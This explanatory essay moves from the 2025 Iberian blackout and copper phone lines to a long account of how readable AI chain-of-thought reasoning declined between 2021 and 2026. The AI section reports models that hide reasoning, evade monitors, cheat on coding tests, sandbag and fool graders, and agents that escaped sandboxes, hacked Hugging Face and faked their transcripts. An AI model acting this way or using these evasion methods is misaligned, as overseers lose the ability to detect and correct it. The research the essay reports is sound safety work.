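Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on a sunny Monday, when wind and solar were supplying about 70 percent of Spain's electricity. The blackout affected some 55 million people. The final investigation did not support the early speculation, recorded in Agora Energiewende's *The Iberian Blackout*, that blamed solar and wind for their lack of inertia. Bialek, an engineer at Imperial College London, writes that Spain had adequate inertia and that inertia played no part in the blackout.

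A panel of 49 experts convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, investigated the blackout. Its *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) attributes the collapse to several interacting causes, most of them related to voltage.

#### Why the voltage rose

Voltage depends on reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment twice in every cycle without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, and equipment that produces it, such as a lightly loaded transmission line, raises the voltage. Reactive power travels poorly over long distances, so operators have to control voltage locally.

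The grid oscillated twice in the half hour before the blackout. Investigators traced the first oscillation to the inverter controls of a plant in southern Spain. The second was a familiar pattern in which generators in Iberia swing against those in eastern Europe. Operators stopped the oscillations by reconnecting lines and cutting exports to France, but this left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage.

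Shortly after 12:32, large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. Spanish rules had these plants absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output. A plant that absorbed 20 units at full power, for example, would absorb only 10 at half power, even if the voltage was already too high. The voltage rose further, and at 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW disconnected about 20 seconds later, then 928 MW within roughly a second. Each loss removed more equipment that absorbed reactive power, so the voltage rose again and more plants disconnected.

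By 12:33:19 the Iberian grid was falling out of step with the rest of Europe. Automatic equipment disconnected customers, as it had in Britain. This helps when there is too little generation, but here it made the overvoltage worse, although the investigators found that blocking it would not have saved the grid. The last link to France disconnected at 12:33:24.

#### What might have stopped it

The panel simulated the collapse with much more inertia, and Iberia still lost step with Europe. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the simulations also showed that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Spain had some of that capacity, but could not use it in time:

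- Conventional generators are the main means of controlling voltage. Only ten were on duty for this in Spain, fewer than usual, and several did not absorb as much as the rules required. There was no penalty for falling short.
- Shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, were available, but about 42 percent of their capacity was disconnected. Staff had to switch them by hand. In France about half can connect automatically.
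- Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal. That left almost no margin before plants could disconnect, and some disconnected even below 435.

Wind and solar plants could have helped, because their inverters can adjust reactive power in response to the voltage. Plants above 1 MW in Portugal already did this, and Portugal had no disconnections until the voltage surge in Spain spread across the border. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had asked to change the rule and was waiting for regulators to approve it, according to UKERC. Red Eléctrica began authorizing renewable plants to control voltage in October 2025, six months after the blackout.

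Miguel de Simón Martín of the University of León points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *Final blackout report by European operators* that the investigators could not establish why certain generators disconnected, partly because their owners said they did not record such events. But the finding on inertia does not depend on the missing records, which concern individual plants.

The popular account was right that the change in generation mattered. A conventional station that was running to sell energy could also control voltage nearby. As wind and solar displaced such stations, voltage control became scarcer in the south-west, where most of the new plants were. Unlike inertia, voltage control was a stated duty with its own rules and equipment. Spain had kept the duty but had not ensured that enough plants could perform it. The Spanish competition authority opened proceedings against Red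 Eléctrica and the large generating companies in April 2026, and had not announced results by August.

### Telephones that needed no plug

The recovery in Spain and Portugal took up to 16 hours and was slowed by failed voice links between companies. The panel recommended that grid operators and important power stations have at least 24 hours of backup for voice calls, independent of the public networks. Households with copper telephone lines used to have this kind of backup without arranging it.

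A traditional exchange sends direct current at about 50 volts down a pair of copper wires. Lifting the handset completes the circuit, which signals to the exchange that someone wants to make a call, and the same current powers the phone. The earliest telephones had their own batteries. From the 1890s, companies moved the power supply to the exchange, largely because one big battery was easier to maintain than thousands of small ones. They deliberately gave exchanges enough backup power to keep the network running. As a by-product, phones also worked in houses without mains power. Cordless phones never had this protection because their base stations plug into the wall, so many households had given it up long before fibre arrived.

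Optical fibre carries light and cannot supply useful electricity to an ordinary home. A terminal in the house converts the light into electrical signals, and a router connects the phone. Both need mains power. A digital phone service over a copper broadband line also needs mains power, because it depends on the router.

#### Telecare alarms

Britain's telephone companies want to close the old network because it is ageing and spare parts are hard to find. They first planned to close it by December 2025, but in May 2024 BT moved the date to 31 January 2027, partly to allow more time for customers with telecare alarms.

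About 1.8 million people in the United Kingdom use telecare. Typically, an older or disabled person presses a button on a pendant, and a unit in the home calls a monitoring centre. Many older units send information as audible tones, which a digital line can distort. Even a unit with its own battery may fail in a power cut if the router has none.

In late 2023 Virgin Media reported serious incidents in which telecare alarms had failed after the company moved customers to digital lines. The government then persuaded the main providers to sign a charter, and they paused compulsory moves. In December 2025 the telecoms regulator, Ofcom, fined Virgin Media £23.8 million for failing to protect telecare customers during the move to digital lines.

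#### One hour of backup

Ofcom issued its guidance in 2018, well before most customers had moved off powered lines. Providers must give people who depend on a landline, such as those with no mobile signal at home, at least one free means of calling the emergency services for at least an hour during a power cut. A battery or a mobile phone meets the requirement. Like the artificial sound of electric cars, it is a mandated substitute for a lost by-product.

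One hour of backup would have been enough in August 2019, when everyone had power again within 45 minutes, but it would have covered only a small part of the Iberian blackout. After Storm Arwen struck Britain in November 2021, nearly 4,000 homes had no electricity for more than a week. Longer backup needs a bigger battery. If a terminal and router together draw 12 watts, they need 12 watt-hours for one hour of backup and 192 for 16 hours.

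A mobile phone works without the router but needs a working mast, which a long power cut can disable too. The rule also helps only people whose providers know they depend on a landline, and a provider may have no record of a customer's alarm.

In late 2026 the closure was still due on 31 January 2027. BT has developed an interim service that lets some customers, including telecare users, keep a copper line powered from the exchange. The service is meant to last only until about 2030, when BT expects to be closing many of the exchanges.

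## Readable reasoning in AI models, 2021 to 2026

Many language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers adopted this text, called a chain of thought, because it led to better answers. It also protects people, because a person or another program can check it for signs of cheating or sabotage. AI researchers warned that readable reasoning was fragile while models still had it, just as engineers knew in advance that power grids would lose inertia. By the end of 2026, researchers had measured a decline in readability.

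### Why writing helps

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. Nearly all leading models use a design called the Transformer, which works roughly like this:

1. The model turns each token of the text so far into a long list of numbers, called a vector.
2. It passes the vectors through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer combines a token's vector with those of earlier tokens.
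3. The top layer gives a probability for every possible next token.
4. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the stack again.

Results move only from lower layers to higher ones. Something the model works out in layer 80 cannot return to layer 1 unless it affects the token that the program picks, which goes back in at the bottom. Before it writes anything, a model with 100 layers can therefore carry out at most about 100 steps that each depend on the one before. If it first writes 500 tokens, the limit rises to about

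500 × 100 = 50,000 steps.

Suppose a shop has 100 lamps, sells 40, doubles what is left, and gives away a quarter. Each result (60, 120, 90) depends on the last. A good model can manage three such steps internally, but a long enough chain would need more layers than the model has. If it writes each result down, it can read the number back and continue.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, compare a model's written reasoning to working memory. They conclude that any long enough series of dependent steps must pass through this text at some point. The text therefore contains information the model uses, but people may not be able to understand it.

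### From scratchpads to reasoning models

In 2021 researchers at Google trained language models to write intermediate results on what they called a scratchpad, for tasks such as adding long numbers. The following year another Google team found that large models would write out their steps without special training if the prompt included a few worked examples. This method became known as chain-of-thought prompting.

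According to *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), researchers soon found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question was enough to make a model write out its reasoning. The paper also describes a later method, STaR, which made the written steps part of training. The model wrote solutions, and researchers trained it further on those that reached the right answer.

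Reinforcement learning extended this idea. The model attempts many problems, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that earn a reward. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that results from mid-2023 first gave his team confidence that it could do this at scale. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in 2025. DeepSeek also trained a version called R1-Zero, rewarding it only for correct answers and for following a set format, not for the content of its reasoning.

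### How far the readability was accidental

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why the reasoning is readable. Models first learn to predict human writing, so they strongly tend to use words as people do. They can also do only a limited amount of serial work for each token, so they have to write out long reasoning. Neither of these was a safety measure. A model could in principle use words to mean something different from what people mean by them and still reach correct answers.

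Early chain of thought therefore meets the first criterion for an accidental safety property, because its inventors wanted better answers and were not trying to make models easier to supervise.

Reasoning models are a more mixed case. Companies reward a chatbot's ordinary answers for looking helpful and harmless. If they rewarded its reasoning in the same way, the model could learn to leave out whatever looked bad. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) instead describes the chain of thought as a private space whose contents training does not punish. Some developers thus noticed that the reasoning was readable, though they had not designed it to be, and tried to preserve this by not training on how the text looked. Control forces in aircraft also began as a side effect that engineers later protected on purpose.

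Safety also came to depend on models' written reasoning. In November 2026 OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study by Jeffrey Wang, Aiden Low and colleagues. It describes the ability to monitor models as a core part of the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and says that OpenAI had so far relied partly on chains of thought for this monitoring.

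### Shorter text and rewards for right answers

The 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues had about forty authors, including researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. They distinguish reasoning that a model has to write out, because the task needs more sequential steps than its layers can perform, from reasoning that it only tends to write out. Monitors can rely more on the necessary text, since training can change the tendency to write the rest. They also describe several pressures that could make either kind less useful to a reader.

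One is the cost of the text. Every token takes computing time, so a developer may subtract a small penalty for length from the reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and each token costs 0.0001. An explanation of 200 tokens then costs

200 × 0.0001 = 0.02 points.

If the length penalty on a passage of reasoning offsets a gain of 2 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer, training will favour keeping the passage only if it raises that chance by more than 2 points, whether or not it helps a reader. This is the situation in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, in which an optimizer cuts anything that uses resources and does not count towards its goal. OpenAI found that models with longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, which suggests that length penalties would make monitoring harder, but the comparison did not test such penalties directly.

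Rewarding only correct answers creates a different risk, because nothing keeps the reasoning in ordinary language. Earlier experiments had found that models trained this way could drift from legible English. DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed languages within a single chain of thought. For R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward, based on the share of words in the intended language. DeepSeek reported that this slightly reduced performance, but accepted the loss because the text was easier to read.

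That is one of the few measurements of how much performance a model loses when its reasoning is kept legible, and the loss was small. But the reward ensured only that the text stayed in one language. It could not measure whether the text accurately reflected the computation behind the answer, and keeping the text informative may reduce performance more than keeping it in English or Chinese.

OpenAI's early evidence on this pressure was reassuring. In two of its large reinforcement learning runs, the company found that the reasoning became easier to monitor early on and did not become materially harder to monitor later. It warned that two runs could not rule out a decline with much more training.

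#### Can the working be wrong when the answer is right?

Puduppully and colleagues tested this on artificial school maths problems, whose solutions a program can check line by line. They trained small models on correct working. On problems like those in training, correct answers nearly always came with valid working. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6 percent of the correct answers came with invalid working. More than half of these solutions passed every check of form and arithmetic, and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities.

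The researchers also trained models on reasoning steps taken from unrelated problems. These models wrote steps that had nothing to do with the question, yet they still solved nearly every problem of up to four operations. On problems with fifteen operations, they solved only 20 percent, compared with 99 percent for the models trained on correct steps. This fits the distinction that Korbak and colleagues draw, since the models needed meaningful text for long problems but not for short ones.

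The researchers got a more worrying result from a milder change, shuffling a small part of the training text. The models were about as accurate as before, even on the longest problems, but the checker rejected every solution they wrote. A person might still follow lightly shuffled sentences, and these models learned by imitation rather than from rewards. Still, the experiment shows that text can help a model reach the right answer without being a valid explanation of it.

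### Training on how the text looks

Developers can also reward or punish the reasoning itself, for example to make it shorter or remove offensive content. The danger is that the model learns to write acceptable reasoning while behaving as before. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, the technical paper behind OpenAI's 2025 evaluations, Guan, Wang and colleagues deliberately applied this kind of pressure during training, and their tests detected the damage.

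Korbak and colleagues do not rule out training on the text. Feedback on individual steps might make models reason more safely, or help people supervise tasks whose results are hard to judge. The researchers think more research is needed on when the benefit is worth the loss.

Training can put pressure on a model's reasoning even when the reasoning is not directly rewarded. The same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to look good can change the reasoning too. If people who rate answers also see the reasoning, their preferences may affect later training even when the reward formula ignores the reasoning.

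Fixing problems that a model's reasoning reveals can have a similar effect. Suppose a model finds 100 ways to cheat in its training exercises and mentions 80 of them in its reasoning. If developers close those 80 loopholes, the next model can learn only the 20 that went unmentioned. Cheating becomes rarer, but what remains may be harder to see, even though nobody trained a model to hide anything. Developers still have good reason to close the 80 loopholes, because leaving them open would train the next model to cheat.

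### Reasoning outside the text

As models improve, they can do more work within their layers, so a task that once required written steps may no longer need them. A monitor that reads those steps then depends on the model continuing to write them when it doesn't have to. Developers can cause this change just by improving a model, without intending it.

New designs could speed up the change by letting models reason in vectors instead of words. They are attractive partly because a word is a narrow channel. If a model chooses from 100,000 tokens, each one can carry at most

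log₂ 100,000 ≈ 17 bits.

A vector of 4,000 16-bit numbers can hold 64,000 bits. A model may use only part of that capacity, but turning the vector into a single word discards most of it. Some experimental designs instead feed the vector directly back into the model. Others run the text through the same layers several times before choosing a token. Repeating 100 layers four times allows 400 dependent steps per token instead of 100.

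Such models might not need to put any of their reasoning into words. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, interviewed 25 experts for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report published in May 2026. The experts disagreed about whether these designs would replace text-based reasoning.

### Measuring monitorability

Monitorability is how well an observer can predict or detect a model's behaviour from what the model shows. It depends on the observer as well as the model. Guan and colleagues point out that an accurate explanation in French is useless to a monitor that can't read French.

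To measure it, researchers need cases where they already know what the model did. OpenAI used three approaches to build 13 evaluations across 24 test environments.

| Approach | What the researchers do | Example | What the monitor looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change one part of the prompt and see whether behaviour changes | Add a hint that a professor favours answer D | Signs that the hint influenced the answer |
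| Process | Choose problems with only a few known solutions | Find the speed of a particle from its lifetime and path, with three accepted methods | Use of an accepted method |
| Outcome property | Set a task whose result reveals what happened | Set a coding task that no honest program can complete | Signs that the model cheated to pass |

The score is the share of real cases that the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 tasks. The monitor catches 80 of these and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 honest ones, so its score is

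0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72.

A monitor that never flags anything would be right in 90 percent of these tasks, but it would score zero. One that flags tasks at random half the time would score 0.25. If another model cheats more often and the monitor is equally good at spotting it, the score stays the same. Ordinary accuracy would change, which would make the two models hard to compare.

The intervention tests need an adjustment, because a model might have picked the hinted answer anyway. Imagine a question with four choices. Without a hint, the model guesses and picks D 25 percent of the time. With the hint, it follows the professor 80 percent of the time and otherwise guesses, so it picks D in

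0.80 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 85 percent of attempts.

The hint raised the share of D answers by 60 points, from 25 to 85 percent. From these two totals alone, researchers can be sure only that the hint caused at least 60 of every 85 D answers, or about 71 percent. A monitor that finds signs of the hint in at least that share of D answers gets the maximum detection score. In this example the hint actually caused 94 percent of them, so a monitor could miss many cases and still get the maximum score. The researchers therefore recommend tests in which the model would rarely give the hinted answer by chance.

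#### What OpenAI found in 2025

Most of the leading models OpenAI tested were fairly easy to monitor, but not perfectly so. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only actions and final answers. OpenAI could test only models whose full reasoning was available, which left out rival models whose developers publish only a summary.

Monitors did poorly mostly on simple kinds of bad behaviour, such as agreeing with users to please them. They also missed cases in which a model falsely reported finishing a task after a tool had failed. Such a lie takes little planning, so the model does not need to write anything about it first.

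OpenAI also found that a company can make a model's reasoning easier to monitor by running a smaller model that writes more of it, instead of a large model that writes little. The smaller model can do nearly as well but uses more computing power, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". This method changes how much the model writes, while DeepSeek's reward changes the language it writes in. The estimate of the extra computing power comes from a single training run at each model size, so the exact amount is uncertain.

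Asking the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", also helped. Most of the extra information came from the reasoning it wrote before replying rather than from the reply.

### Faithfulness is a different question

Faithfulness is how far a chain of thought reflects the computation that produced the answer. A chain of thought can leave out most of that computation and still reveal that a model is cheating, so Guan and colleagues argue that monitors do not need complete faithfulness. Conversely, a faithful chain of thought may be too hard for the monitor to judge.

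Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, describe a monitor that failed despite having plenty of information. They had DeepSeek-14B look for security flaws in code. When they altered a pattern inside the model associated with identifying a flaw, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random alterations. This is modest evidence that the written step was connected with the model's real computation.

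A jury of three AI models then received the code, the reasoning, the answer and the correct solution. Its verdicts on the analyses matched the human labels in 42 percent of cases, while always answering "correct" would have matched 53 percent. In one case the jury unanimously accepted a claim about a memory error that could not occur. Two human experts agreed with each other much more often than the jury agreed with either, so the jury's ability was at least part of the problem.

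In the other experiment, a monitor correctly identified whether an authority's hint had changed a model's answer. But a simple rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the monitor's success was not evidence that the reasoning was faithful, or even that the monitor had to read it.

Monitorability is the more direct measure of whether people can catch bad behaviour, while faithfulness matters more when investigators want to know why a model acted as it did. A company that reports only faithfulness could miss a weak monitor. If it reports only successful detection, that success could depend on something other than the reasoning.

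### The decline in 2026

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, reported that models were still poor at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning. This was good news because a model that can leave chosen subjects out of its reasoning could use that ability to mislead a monitor. Larger models had more control, but models had less when they reasoned for longer or had more training after the initial stage.

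On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The release documents included a review by AISI, which found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of earlier models. The Stack quoted Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying that Astra could solve much harder problems without showing its reasoning and had more control over what the reasoning contained.

OpenAI acknowledges that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but the cause is disputed. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a report that Astra uses a design that repeats its layers. According to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026), OpenAI disputes that reporting. The company says the change was unintentional and denies that the reasoning has moved to a hidden layer.

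TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Pachocki, who are on different sides of the argument, had both signed the 2025 position paper. Greenblatt found Astra's unwritten maths "extremely concerning". Pachocki said he wanted to prevent confused reporting from setting off a race towards models that nobody can monitor.

#### From 6 minutes to 40

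AISI published a fuller report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, on 2 December. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in it that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

Researchers tested models on maths problems that they had to solve without writing any steps, and rated the problems by how long a student strong at competition maths would need. The best earlier model could solve problems rated at about 6 minutes, and Astra could solve problems rated at about 40, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Both figures are estimates of difficulty, not the time the models took.

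A separate analysis from September, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, covers more than maths. It estimates the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, at which a model succeeds half the time without written reasoning. For the earlier GPT-5.5, the figure was about 3 minutes. For Astra, the estimate is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

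That range depends heavily on an assumption about how Astra would do on hard tasks. Astra scored at least 98 percent on 10 of the 37 tests, so there were too few hard tasks to find its limit. The analysts' first calculation, on the 31 tests with short answers, gave two and a half hours. They then added ten imaginary tests with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would fail them all, which cut the estimate to about 19 minutes. A commenter objected that Astra might well solve some two-hour tasks, and concluded only that its limit was probably above 8 minutes.

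Astra's ability also varied between tests. Among the 16 with usable results, the limit ranged from 15 seconds for a type of number puzzle to 2.6 hours for a test of monitoring, and was typically 2 or 3 minutes. A single figure such as 40 minutes therefore describes maths better than reasoning in general. The upward trend is less doubtful, since Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 tests, and its score on competition maths without written steps rose from 39 to 77 percent.

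Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt raised that maths score by another 12 points. The numbers contained no information about the problems, but they gave the model more tokens over which to compute. Extra text can help a model without revealing anything about its reasoning.

The speed of the change surprised the analysts too. According to a mirrored copy of the post, they had used data up to April 2026 to predict that unwritten reasoning could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

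#### Why better models need less text

OpenAI's lifecycle study links the decline to ordinary progress. It examined two indirect measures of monitorability: how well a model reasons without writing, and how well it controls what it writes. Unwritten reasoning improved with some changes of design and with lower perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next,

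perplexity = e^(−average of ln p).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8. If that probability rises to 1 in 7, the perplexity falls to 7.

Lowering perplexity is the main goal of pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. A developer can drop a length penalty or decide not to reward polite reasoning, but it can't easily stop making its models better at predicting text. This makes unwritten reasoning a harder problem than the pressures that come from particular rewards. draganover also finds a strong correlation between perplexity and unwritten reasoning across models. This doesn't establish the cause by itself, but it fits the explanation that models with more capable layers need to write out less of their reasoning.

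The study found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. But in OpenAI's March result, control fell with more training after the initial stage, so the effect may depend on what that training contains. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

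AISI similarly found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving certain content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so they do not show how often models do this in ordinary use. AISI also found that recent models were better at getting past monitors that could see only their actions.

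#### How much protection is left

According to 凤凰网科技, AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when bad behaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. It sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

Readers of the September analysis disagreed about how serious the new limit was. One argued that even 4 minutes of unwritten planning would be enough for a model to consider escaping and choose actions that looked harmless, and that it could do this repeatedly during a long task. Another thought 15 to 60 minutes was too little for elaborate plans if companies used good monitors, but doubted that companies would use them.

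The structure of the Transformer gives some support to the second view. A model can repeatedly reason in short stretches without writing anything down, but to link these into one very long chain it has to carry results forward through the text. The words it uses for this might look harmless to a monitor. A design that passes vectors back into the model would remove the need to carry results through text at all.

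## What preserved these properties, and whether it would work for AI reasoning

People eventually found at least a partial remedy for most of the lost protections. The table counts years from the change in technology, or from the nearest known date, so the figures are rough. A zero means somebody acted before or during the change. The radiation machine's interlocks were a deliberate safeguard and appear only for comparison.

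| Property | What removed it | How people noticed | Years to a remedy | Remedy | Still unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat of traffic signals | LEDs | Blocked lenses and crashes | Over 20; in trials in 2022 | Heated lenses | Snow still covers ordinary LEDs |
| Smell of coal gas | Odorless fuels | Leaks and explosions | About 50 from first odorant to Texas rule | Required odorant | Odorant fade; people who cannot smell |
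| Force on the control column | Hydraulics | Designers foresaw it | 0 | Artificial feel | Faulty sensors |
| Linked pilots' controls | Independent sidesticks | Dispute after a crash | 30 | Motorized sticks that move together | Aircraft without them |
| Overheard radio calls | Text messages | Researchers tested it early | 0 | Voice kept near airports | Fewer calls to overhear elsewhere |
| Bookkeepers' audit trail | Computers that overwrote balances | Accountants studied the machines | 8 | Tax rules requiring a trail | Companies that control the evidence |
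| Radiation machine interlocks | Software | Six overdoses | 5 | New hardware | Software replacing hardware elsewhere |
| Slow-burning joists | Thinner joists | Collapses and fire tests | About 30 | Gypsum board or equal endurance | Bare solid joists also collapse |
| Engine noise | Electric motors | Casualty studies | About 20 | Artificial sound | Unclear whether it works |
| Paper ballots | Touchscreens | A disputed election | About 17 in most states | Paper records and audits | Voters rarely check printouts |
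| Grid inertia | Solar and wind power | Engineers foresaw it | 0 | New relay settings; paid inertia | Gas stations kept running for stability |
| Powered phone lines | Optical fibre | The regulator foresaw it | 0 | One hour of backup | Longer power cuts |
| Readable AI reasoning | More capable models, possibly new designs | Tests by companies and AISI | No binding remedy yet | Voluntary norms | Enforcement |

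In most of the rows with a zero, an aircraft maker, a grid operator or a telecoms regulator knew about the property and was responsible for the whole system. AI researchers also knew early that readable reasoning was useful and fragile, but nobody is responsible for all the models.

### Measuring reasoning and training on the measure

The old remedies may not work for AI reasoning, mainly because a model trained on how its reasoning looks can learn to write text that looks right, whereas an odorant does not change in response to being smelled.

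Guan and colleagues produced the effect deliberately. They rewarded one model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its reasoning became much shorter, and some of it was eventually only filler words such as "Weasel". They penalized another model for mentioning three topics, including cheating, and only one of their 13 evaluations showed a decline, so a company with fewer tests could have missed it.

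In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to pass the coding tests it could see while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. The version they chose to study cheated on 86 percent of its tasks, and the monitor caught 1.4 percent of the cheating.

OpenAI has also seen a milder, unintended form. In a few cases during the training of its leading models, text in a model's final answer fooled the monitor. The text seemed to be written for the program that graded the answers.

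The historical cases contrast only partly with this one, because companies have always adapted to tests. Boeing's software, for example, gave the control column the force that the rules required, but it could also override a different protection. Gas and timber did not adapt, though, so an inspector who tested them honestly got an accurate result.

The danger depends on what a developer does with a monitorability score. Publishing it puts no direct pressure on the model. Using it to choose between finished models adds a little, since picking the best of eight involves only

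log₂ 8 = 3 bits

of selection. Rewarding the model for a high score adds far more. Each pass-or-fail grade can supply up to one bit, and a training run may include millions of grades.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* says that most policies in this area involve complicated trade-offs, but that developing measures of monitorability and using them in training and deployment decisions has no significant downside. That seems right if the decisions are choices between a few designs. If a company uses the same test to make such choices every month, the effects of selection accumulate, so testers should keep some tests private and replace them regularly.

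### Setting a required level

The gas rule is a good performance standard because the explosive limit determines how much smell is enough. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) contains the closest proposal for AI. A developer would have to show that its model lacks dangerous capabilities when it cannot write out its reasoning, and that a monitor can detect any dangerous capabilities that written reasoning makes possible.

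This states a result and leaves the method open. It is harder to turn into a number, partly because a monitor's errors may not be independent. Suppose a harmful plan takes three written steps and the monitor catches each with a probability of 80 percent. If its misses are independent, the chance that it misses all three is

0.2³ = 0.008,

or less than 1 percent. If it misses them for a shared reason, such as a way of phrasing things that it doesn't recognize, the chance could be as high as 20 percent. A model that has learned to evade the monitor would produce exactly this kind of shared miss.

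It is also getting harder to show that a model is harmless when it doesn't write out its reasoning, because Astra can now solve 40-minute maths problems without doing so. Nobody has established how long the problems would have to be to indicate a dangerous level of ability.

When regulators cannot work out a safe level, they can use the old level as a benchmark, as the American floor rule did. OpenAI reports in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) that it has added monitorability results for models as far back as o3 to its system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and risks. A regulator could use these results to require new models to score at least as well as o3.

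As with timber, the old level may be too low, since o3 was not perfectly monitorable. If two models each hide 10 percent of their harmful plans, the more capable one is more dangerous, so it needs a better monitor. The old level is still a useful minimum while researchers look for a better-justified one, as long as nobody trains models on the benchmark.

### Agreeing on a metric

The two studies of British road casualties reported very different rates for conventional cars, mainly because they used different mileage figures. Measures of AI reasoning could diverge in a similar way.

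*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes scoring a model's reasoning on legibility, which is whether a person can follow it, and coverage, which is whether it contains everything a person would need to produce the same answer. Any capable language model can do the scoring with the paper's published prompt.

OpenAI's tests instead measure whether a monitor can predict a particular behaviour. A model that openly described its cheating but left out half of its calculations could score badly on coverage and well on OpenAI's test for cheating. Both results would be useful, but a rule that required only "monitorable" reasoning would let companies choose the more flattering one.

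Combining scores involves a choice too. Anwar and colleagues rate coverage and legibility from 0 to 4 and take the geometric mean. Complete reasoning that is almost unreadable might score 4 and 1, which gives

√(4 × 1) = 2,

whereas an ordinary average would give 2.5. The geometric mean is stricter with a model that fails on one side, which makes sense because a monitor needs both.

A good metric must also be robust to noise. One of OpenAI's tests checks whether a monitor can tell when a model is sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). The score appeared to fall late in a training run because the model had almost stopped sandbagging, and most of the remaining cases were honest mistakes.

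The test compares how often a model answers incorrectly with and without a reason to sandbag. OpenAI used to keep every question on which the error rate rose. Even when the reason has no real effect, the rate rises by chance up to half the time, so 100 such questions could leave about 50 false cases. OpenAI now splits each question's samples into two parts. It keeps the question only if one part shows a clear rise, which happens by chance about 2.5 times in 100, and calculates the score from the other part. Without this correction, a regulator might have penalized a model for improving.

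In April 2026 OpenAI released most of its test datasets, except those that rely on private or restricted data, so that other companies could report the same figures. But outsiders still cannot run the tests properly on models whose full reasoning is private. Emmons and colleagues say that their scores describe a model's ordinary behaviour and do not replace tests on a model trying to evade its monitor.

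### Keeping an independent record

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on a cybersecurity benchmark when they escaped their sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating.

Their main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts and a message board the agents had used, according to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026). The agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their transcripts because they believed a scoring program would read them. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent, contained successfully faked tool calls, the entries that record an agent's use of other software. METR found only small-scale faking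 but could not rule out that it had missed better attempts.

A chain of thought cannot pass Rivest and Wack's test of software independence, because the model that acts also writes the explanation. A log of the agent's actions can pass if it is kept on a computer the agent cannot reach. This remedy works well for AI reasoning despite its differences from the historical cases, because it doesn't depend on what the model writes.

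A log has other limits. It shows what an agent did but often not why, and investigators need to know why to judge whether it will happen again. Somebody also has to read the log. The investigators used AI agents to help analyze the transcripts, and MINT Research reports that these agents repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and expressed too much confidence.

AI companies also control the evidence, as Fujitsu did with Horizon's logs. Major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data. Henry writes that METR could not question the main model involved, and that OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. An adequate record would therefore include a preserved copy of the model.

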